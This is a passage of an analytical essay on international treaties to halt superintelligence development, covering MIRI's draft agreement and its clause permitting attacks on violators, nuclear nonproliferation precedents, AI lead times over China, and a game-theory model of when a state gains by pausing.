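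Scher and colleagues would allow an attack only if it is necessary and proportionate. The attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the attack to take territory or resources or to change a regime. It must also publish its reasons, its targets and the terms on which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate. Before any attack, a member accused of breaking the treaty has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

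The draft makes it procedurally easier to attack a site than to inspect one. Either the United States or China can veto a short-notice inspection, but no one has to approve an attack. The Executive Council reviews an attack only afterwards, when either power could presumably block a finding against itself. The earlier version's 15-member council, which had ten elected members and decided by majority vote, would have given smaller states more protection against a mistaken or dishonest attack.

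The self-defence clause in the middle-powers agreement rests on treating the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat tantamount to an armed attack.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats without a treaty. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance because its own survival would be at risk whether the rival controlled the resulting system or lost control of it. Each side knows this, so neither should make such a bid. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make their escalation steps clear to each other, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them.

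Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. They also describe how threats could lead to an agreement. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to admit inspectors, who can confirm that a data centre is only running ordinary AI services. No other plan comes as close to using force to win cooperation as well as to stop a project.

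Strategists have long thought it harder to force a government to act than to deter it from acting, and bringing a holdout into a treaty by threat requires forcing it to act. A deterred government can do nothing and pretend it never meant to act, while one that admits inspectors under threat has to give way in public.

### Who gave in over nuclear weapons

MIRI's main precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It offers states without the bomb access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Most members joined without anyone forcing them. They had no weapons programme, and the treaty also bound their neighbours.

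South Korea had to be pushed to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It signed in 1968 but did not ratify, and in the early 1970s, after about 20,000 American troops left, President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme. His government arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. The United States and Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, pressed it to ratify, and it did so in April 1975. The United States then threatened to withhold loans for nuclear power and to reconsider the whole alliance. South Korea gave up the French plant early in 1976.

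Taiwan ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but worked towards a bomb anyway. The United States made it stop in the late 1970s, but the work resumed. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved. American pressure worked both times because Taiwan depended on American support. But Taiwan's signature did not ensure compliance, and the United States needed a spy to discover that the work had resumed.

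The political scientist Nicholas Miller tested whether these cases were typical in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He used worldwide statistics from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that cut off aid to states acquiring the technology for a bomb, which made the threat of sanctions much more believable. After that, states that depended on the United States for trade and security were less likely to start a weapons programme.

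Sanctions rarely stopped nuclear weapons programmes once they had started. Miller argues that the threat of sanctions had already deterred the states most vulnerable to them. Those that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so judging the policy only by the sanctions actually imposed understates its effect. Miller's result is good evidence that the threat of sanctions works, but states that depend on the United States often also have its protection, and so have less need for a bomb. This makes it hard to tell how much of their restraint came from fear of sanctions and how much from feeling safe.

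The threat also depends on the sanctioning government keeping the issue a priority. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that year, the United States wanted Pakistan's help and resumed the aid, and Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons.

### North Korea and Iran

A November 2025 MIRI post calls North Korea and Iran "good historical examples" of how the world can deal with states that seek forbidden technology. They are strange examples, since North Korea succeeded in building nuclear weapons.

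North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, at Soviet urging. In 1993, after inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium, it announced that it was leaving. The United States considered bombing its reactor site but feared a war that would devastate Seoul, and in 1994 it offered fuel oil and two civilian reactors instead. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the test and tightened them repeatedly, but North Korea tested five more bombs by 2017.

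North Korea could endure the sanctions partly because China, which accounts for more than 90% of its recorded trade, never wanted the regime to collapse. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. The 1994 nuclear freeze came closer to success than anything that followed, and North Korea agreed to it mostly in return for promised fuel oil and reactors.

Iran has faced every kind of pressure in Article XII. The Security Council sanctioned it several times. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged its enrichment plant with the Stuxnet computer worm. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from most of the sanctions, so pressure combined with a reward produced an agreement. The United States left that agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying, and Iran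 gradually exceeded the limits.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined nine days later.

The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also left outsiders knowing far less about the programme. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, inspections had until then allowed precise estimates of Iran's enriched uranium. After the first Israeli strikes, Iran broke the agency's seals and moved the containers, and its parliament voted to suspend cooperation with inspectors.

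A second and much larger war began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli officials justified it by citing Iran's nuclear programme, but also its missiles, its support for armed groups abroad and its killing of protesters. Article XII forbids using a protective action as a pretext for wider aims. Iran's experience suggests that the aims of such an action could easily widen, since a general war followed a 12-day bombing campaign by only eight months.

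Pressure seemed to be working in June 2026, when the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the head of the IAEA expected inspections to go ahead, but fighting resumed on 8 July. According to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026), inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by 19 November, and nobody outside Iran could account for its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. The next day, Donald Trump said Iran wanted a deal, but not one he could accept.

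Something similar had happened in Iraq, another of MIRI's precedents. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors and a severe embargo ended Iraq's nuclear programme. When Iraq obstructed the inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998, and inspectors did not return for almost four years. The United States invaded in 2003 over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

| State | Did it depend on the countries pressing it? | Pressure | Result |
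|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1974–76 | Heavily | American threats to loans and the alliance | Ratified the NPT and gave up the plutonium plant |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Heavily | American demands, made twice | Stopped, resumed in secret, stopped again |
| Pakistan, from 1979 | Partly | American aid cuts, soon lifted | Built the bomb |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Little, but it had lost a war to them | Embargo, inspections, bombing | Gave up its programme; the United States invaded anyway |
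| North Korea, from 1993 | Very little | Sanctions, alternating with offers | Built the bomb |
| Iran, from 2006 | Little | Sanctions, sabotage, bombing, war | Accepted limits in 2015; its uranium is now unaccounted for |

Bombing would be an even cruder tool against AI than against Iran's nuclear programme. Uranium is heavy, and Iran needs working centrifuges to enrich more of it. A model's weights fit on a few drives, and copies elsewhere would survive an attack on the data centre that trained them. The attack would destroy chips, which are hard to replace if the coalition controls the supply, so it could set a holdout back a long way. But afterwards the coalition would probably know much less about what the holdout still had.

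### Whom could a coalition coerce?

The nuclear record suggests that sanctions and threats would work best on states like South Korea, Japan or the United Arab Emirates, which have money and engineers but rely on others for defence, trade and chips. If the United States and China led the coalition, such a state would have to defy both its protector and its largest or second-largest trading partner to hold out. Most of these states have no project near the frontier, so the coalition would be deterring them from starting one, and Miller found that threats work at that stage. The United States would probably never have to carry out its threat.

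India would be harder to pressure. The United States and other countries imposed sanctions after its nuclear tests in 1998, but India kept its weapons, and Washington lifted most of the US sanctions within about three years. India is also more valuable to both superpowers now than it was then.

An isolated state such as North Korea has little trade left to lose, but China would help enforce the measures of MIRI's coalition, whereas it softened the sanctions over North Korea's nuclear program. Russia has withstood Western sanctions since 2022 without leaving Ukraine, partly by selling its oil to China and India, but it too would face measures that China helped enforce. Few economies could hold out for long against the United States and China together.

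None of this shows how to coerce the United States or China. China joined the NPT in 1992, but as a recognised nuclear power that could keep its arsenal, and a halt would make no such exception. Both countries also have AI programmes well under way, and Miller found that sanctions seldom worked at that stage. Many likely members of the middle-powers agreement rely on American troops, so they would have very little force to back a claim of self-defence against an American data centre.

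The Cuban missile crisis is perhaps the closest to an exception. In 1962 the United States made a nuclear-armed superpower back down by blockading Cuba and threatening further military action. But the Soviet Union withdrew only its missiles in Cuba and kept the rest of its arsenal. In return it got an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

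Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the same crisis in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) to show that a state might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. For now, they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking the other over research that looks harmless. Many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and nobody knows whether cyberattacks alone could stop a project. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

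The threat is more believable the more the government making it fears extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks its rival's project has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, that an attack has an even chance of stopping the project, and that nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction. The attack then makes sense only if the chance of its starting a nuclear war is below 10%. If the government puts the danger of extinction at 1%, the limit falls to 1%. The rival can reason the same way, so it will ignore threats from a government that doesn't seem to take extinction seriously, and most governments today don't seem to.

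Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that a state could also attack because it expected its rival to keep control of superintelligence and dominate everyone else. This makes MAIM more believable than a threat based on extinction alone, since governments already understand domination. But MAIM might deter only an obvious bid for supremacy, because companies that release a somewhat better model every few months never give a rival an obvious moment to act. MIRI's limit on training compute is a clearer line, although detecting a violation takes inspectors or very good spies.

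### Law, escalation and haste

The UN Charter forbids the use of force except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and China both have vetoes on the Council, so either could block authorisation of force against itself. MIRI's draft says self-defence may have to be pre-emptive because superintelligence could arrive so fast. Some lawyers accept pre-emption when an attack is imminent, but a training run is very different from the attacks they usually have in mind. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

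States that sign Article XII can agree among themselves not to treat such an attack as aggression, but they cannot waive the rights of a state that has not signed. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A coalition could not lawfully bomb a holdout into joining, because a treaty signed under an unlawful threat of force is void. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this rule as highly effective, even though states often break the general ban on force and claim self-defence. The law would therefore probably not stop a frightened power from destroying a data centre, but it would make it harder to turn the attack into a lasting agreement.

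Threats can also make a state hurry. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the Israeli raid prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. A state pursuing superintelligence could be more tempted to hurry, because if it finished first it might no longer need to fear an attack. MIRI acknowledges that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it thought it could get there before anyone stopped it. Other countries might then abandon the treaty and join the race, particularly if they doubted that an attack would work.

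MIRI's plan guards against a holdout racing to build superintelligence mainly by leaving states outside the treaty with too few chips to try. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a large data centre is hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. These are reasonable answers for a state that starts with little hardware, but they are less reassuring about the United States or China, which already have enough chips to try.

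MIRI answers concerns about escalation by saying that a government that understood the danger might attack a superintelligence project with or without a treaty. In its May 2026 summary, MIRI presents the agreement as a way to avoid war, because such a government could first try inspections, a disputes procedure and sanctions. Scher and colleagues admit that they could have left the threat implicit, as similar treaties often do. They made it explicit because a state that knows what will provoke an attack can avoid provoking one, and because written conditions make abuse harder.

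This is persuasive about governments that already fear superintelligence. Most do not, and an explicit right to attack may give them one more reason not to sign. Rendall and colleagues suggest that disbelief in superintelligence, though dangerous in other ways, makes a preventive war less likely. A campaign that convinced only one superpower could therefore make war more likely for a time, because that superpower would see the other's data centres as a threat to its survival.

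The red lines in the middle-powers agreement are meant to be predictable too. But a red line restrains a government only if it expects to be safe as long as it doesn't cross the line. Iran was negotiating with the United States when the bombing began in June 2025, and again when the war began in February 2026. In November its foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, asked for guarantees that Washington was serious and for an agreement that would rule out another war, according to Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026). A holdout deciding whether to open its data centres to American and Chinese inspectors would probably ask for the same.

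## Can other states be brought in before they catch up?

Guarantees of that kind take time to negotiate, and a country that has already stopped its own AI developers may not have much time. It can wait only for the length of its lead time, which is how long it can stop before the next country catches up. After that, a rival that kept going will be ahead and have less reason to sign.

### How long is the American lead?

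Scher and colleagues guess that an American halt would leave about six months before other states catch up, and measurements of existing models support this. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

Reports from 2026 give different estimates of how far China lags. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap in performance had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Epoch AI found that the best models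 with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Chinese companies publish many such models, but so do others, so this is only a rough guide to China's lag.

A gap between models can be small in score and still amount to several months. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, only 5% below the 152 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the same month. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147 in April, so DeepSeek was still several months behind. The delay in months matters more than the difference in score to a country deciding whether to stop.

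Their guess that a third country would take a couple of years to catch up with a joint halt looks less certain. Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, so Mistral may have been as little as seven months behind. But the margin of error is wide, and its lower end would put Medium 3 level with GPT-4 of March 2023, so a couple of years is towards the slow end of what this one comparison suggests. Mistral could also buy American chips, which a coalition would try to prevent.

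### How long did other treaties take?

The waits in this table start on the day governments could first sign, so they leave out years of negotiation.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Took effect | Powers that joined late | Their wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | March 1970 | China and France, 1992 | 24 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | April 1972 | March 1975 | France and China, 1984 | 12 years |
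| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | China, 1991; India, 1992 | About 4 and 5 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | Russia, November 1997 | Nearly 5 years |

China's wait before joining the Montreal Protocol was the shortest of these, and it was more than six times as long as the average American lead over China in AI. China took that long even though it had money, extra time and new chemicals to help it decide.

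The dates exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a government can change its behavior before joining a treaty. France announced in 1968 that it would behave as if it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it later agreed to sell South Korea a plutonium plant. The early members also had no need to hurry, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept their nuclear weapons while they waited for China and France to join.

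A crisis can make governments move much faster. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and it took effect a month later. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had discussed a nuclear test ban since 1958 and signed one within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention 24 days after the attack.

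Any of these would fit, or nearly fit, within the American lead. But the Chernobyl convention only required states to share information. The test ban still allowed underground tests, and France and China refused to sign it. Syria was a weak state under threat of bombing by a superpower, and inspectors later found that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons. Syria could join so quickly because the treaty, and an organisation to run it, already existed.

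### Whose ban starts the clock?

A ban in Britain would barely delay the world's leading AI companies, even though Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro was at or near the top of Epoch AI's index at the end of 2025. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says frontier companies in the United States are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so if DeepMind stopped completely, another company would soon reach the same point. Canada has no frontier developer, so a Canadian ban would slow progress even less.

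For the same reason, Britain and Canada would lose little by waiting for others. Neither would be giving up a national lead, and a ban that lasted five years before a treaty took effect would leave them in about as much danger as before. Only an American ban would remove much of the immediate risk and start using up the US lead over China.

This suggests an order for the national-first plans in which countries away from the frontier could ban superintelligence early and spend years recruiting others, while the United States and China would stop last and together. ControlAI's work in Britain and Canada fits that order, but Miotti's proposal that the United States ban superintelligence at home first fits only if the American government can reach an agreement with China within months.

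### When does it pay to stop first?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, 2026) uses game theory to work out when stopping serves a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause, where pausing means developing very carefully, not ending development. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would be a catastrophe for both. A pausing state moves more slowly but can still win, and it runs no such risk.

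The outcome depends on four variables:

- The capability gap (Δ) is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, if the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control (C) is measured in multiples of what a safe victory is worth.
- Uncertainty (σ) about what it takes to build superintelligence makes a lead count for less.

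Roussel and colleagues find four situations. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust", each state pauses if it is sure the other will, and races otherwise. In "Subversion", the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it.

This example uses the formulas in the paper's appendix. It assumes that the winner takes everything (W = 1), losing control is twice as bad as winning is good (C = 2), uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1) and the leader is ahead by 0.2 (Δ = 0.2). The units are arbitrary, so 0.2 does not correspond to any number of months. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), or 88%. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5. Each cell below gives the leader's score, then the laggard's, then the chance of catastrophe.

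| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 (0%) | 0.51, 0.21 (6%) |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 (15%) | 0.45, −0.20 (15%) |

The leader scores higher by pausing and the laggard by racing, whatever the other does. The leader therefore pauses while the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

Critics of a halt expect this. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argued in October 2025 that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues recount that the institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. In the worked case, the laggard does gain a lot, but the leader still does better by pausing than by racing, because its pause cuts the chance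 of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%. The objection is decisive only for a government that cares much more about losing to China than about losing control of AI. Here, the leader would race only if C were below about 1.4.

The laggard would follow the leader's pause if C were above about 3.6. The next table shows how the stable outcomes change with C, and what happens if the laggard catches up.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Leader ahead by 0.2 | The two states level |
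|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.5 | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both race |
| 3 | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause or both race |
| 5 | Both pause | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A halt by the leader helps most where the table gives two possible outcomes, because the barrier there is a lack of trust. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the real contest is of this kind. In their view, anyone who expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to bring a high risk of war and of losing control of the superintelligence. Informed states that put survival first would then race only if they believed others would. A national ban could help because it is public, so a rival can see it before deciding whether to race. The rival would still have to believe that the ban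 covered secret government projects.

The same ban gives a lagging state a better chance of winning if that state would race anyway. When both states would otherwise race, the ban leaves the one that halts worse off by its own reckoning. If the two states are level and C is 1, stopping alone cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%.

Roussel and colleagues model a single decision, but their table also suggests what might happen if the leader halts and waits. As the laggard catches up, the situation moves from the middle column to the right-hand one. If C is 5, the laggard's best choice at first is to pause too, but once the two are level, each might race for fear that the other will. If C is 1.5, the leader goes back to racing. Waiting can also help. If C is 3, a laggard that has caught up may be willing to pause, because it now has a good chance of winning safely and less need to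 gamble. The leader would have to estimate how much its rival feared losing control, and its estimate might be wrong.

### What the model leaves out

Unlike the pause in this model, a real halt would have no winner while it lasted. Suppose a lasting tie is worth 0.5 to each state. With the other numbers unchanged, the laggard would prefer the tie to racing against a stopped leader once C was above 2.3, instead of 3.6. But a leader that halted alone and never resumed would be certain to lose eventually. At C = 2, it would score −0.3, compared with 0.45 for racing. A full halt is therefore easier for the laggard to accept but much more dangerous for a leader that nobody follows, which is a strong reason to put a time limit on a halt by one country.

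The result also depends on how risky each government thinks racing is. If the laggard put the danger at 1.5% instead of 15%, and still expected the same gain in speed from racing, it would follow the leader's pause only if C were at least about 45. A government might well accept a value that high if it expected extinction, but it would not if it expected a serious, recoverable accident.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, so a moratorium may be closer to serving their interests than most people assume. Their evidence, mostly from the United States and Britain, includes American opinion polls, an executive order by President Biden and the first safety institutes. In the worked case, though, the success of the leader's pause depends on the view of the laggard, which today is China. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear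 bent on racing to superintelligence, and they recommend that the United States take safety measures on its own as well as through cooperation. If they are right about China, an early American halt would have a better chance than the American Enterprise Institute supposes. But China's behaviour while it is behind may not show what it would do if the United States stopped and China had a chance to take the lead.

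The model has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would shrink the range of cases in which a moratorium serves a state's interest. They also find that the range widens if the loser keeps part of the prize or if uncertainty grows. In the worked case, the laggard would follow once C was above 2.2 if the loser kept 30% of the prize, or above 1.6 if uncertainty doubled. A government can do little about uncertainty, but it can promise to share the benefits of AI. Both ControlAI's joint laboratory and Plan A include such a promise.

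### Researchers and companies that leave

A halt could also shorten the lead time if it led skilled people to move abroad. According to MIRI, so few researchers can advance frontier AI that even a small number moving to a country outside the agreement would disproportionately help that country's programme. Companies in member states could also set up secret research there. Many researchers at American companies come from other countries, including China, and could go home if their work became illegal.

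MIRI's plan would make it riskier and less rewarding for researchers to leave to continue banned work. Those who did could face arrest. Inspectors would interview scientists and place auditors in some organisations, and whistleblowers could get asylum. Governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states, as the United States already does with staff at some important research offices. They would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make it more expensive for a holdout state to hire them.

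These measures would work best if many states joined. A single country can fund new jobs for its researchers and prosecute its own citizens when they return, but it cannot expect much help from a government that has hired them. Britain would have particular trouble, since a DeepMind employee could move to California and keep working for the same parent company. The United States has more power over relocation because it can refuse to license chips for a company's new data centres abroad, but its researchers could still join a laboratory that already had chips. MIRI does not estimate how many would leave, so it is hard to say how much of a six-month lead this would remove.

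Companies in countries outside the agreement could also make it harder for those countries to join. MIRI thinks these companies would have a reason to lobby against joining beyond the cost of complying, because they would keep the profits from more powerful AI but would not have to pay for a disaster that killed everyone. The longer a halt covers only some countries, the larger these companies are likely to grow, and the more influence they will have over whether their governments sign.

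### Designs that avoid a long wait

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends, tries to avoid the problem by letting development continue at first. Auditors would examine models above a compute threshold and their developers' security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Since the same test would apply to every member, none would give up its lead until a dangerous model appeared.

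In return, the treaty gives up the certainty of a halt and relies on the auditors to notice the danger in time. Its proponents describe tests of AI models as an immature science and cite the British institute's view that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. If a country's leading company were ordered to stop, its government would readily argue that passing such a test does not prove the model dangerous. States that stay out can still catch up once members pause, so the treaty would have to include China before its first serious order.

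Under MIRI's paired steps, neither superpower has to stop first, but the process is slower. Companies in both countries keep developing AI while diplomats negotiate, and either government can delay the process by refusing the next step. In September 2026 the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which would be an early step in such a process.

Amodei wants to use part of the American lead without giving it up. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for alignment. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. The American legislation he proposes would instead include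 a waiting period. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Training and other research could continue during that time.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model. Both figures are medians and very uncertain. The delays fit within a seven-month lead over China, but they are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

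Anthropic's voluntary steps would cause even less delay. The company will try a 14-day wait, which Lifland expects to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company continues the practice. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continued in the meantime, though Amodei called the postponement "very substantial".

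According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers worries about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This is a sensible case for a delay of a few months, but it means no longer trying to stop superintelligence, and the delay itself gives China no reason to slow down. Amodei separately wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

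Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

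This limits the damage from a halt that nobody follows, but it weakens the halt as a signal, because China would know that the United States was ready to start again. China could also keep talking while its companies caught up. A published deadline, like the one in the American nuclear-test law of 1992, would make such stalling harder, but it would have to fall well before the American lead ran out. Four months, for example, would be enough to conclude an agreement and start inspections only if both governments already broadly accepted a text.
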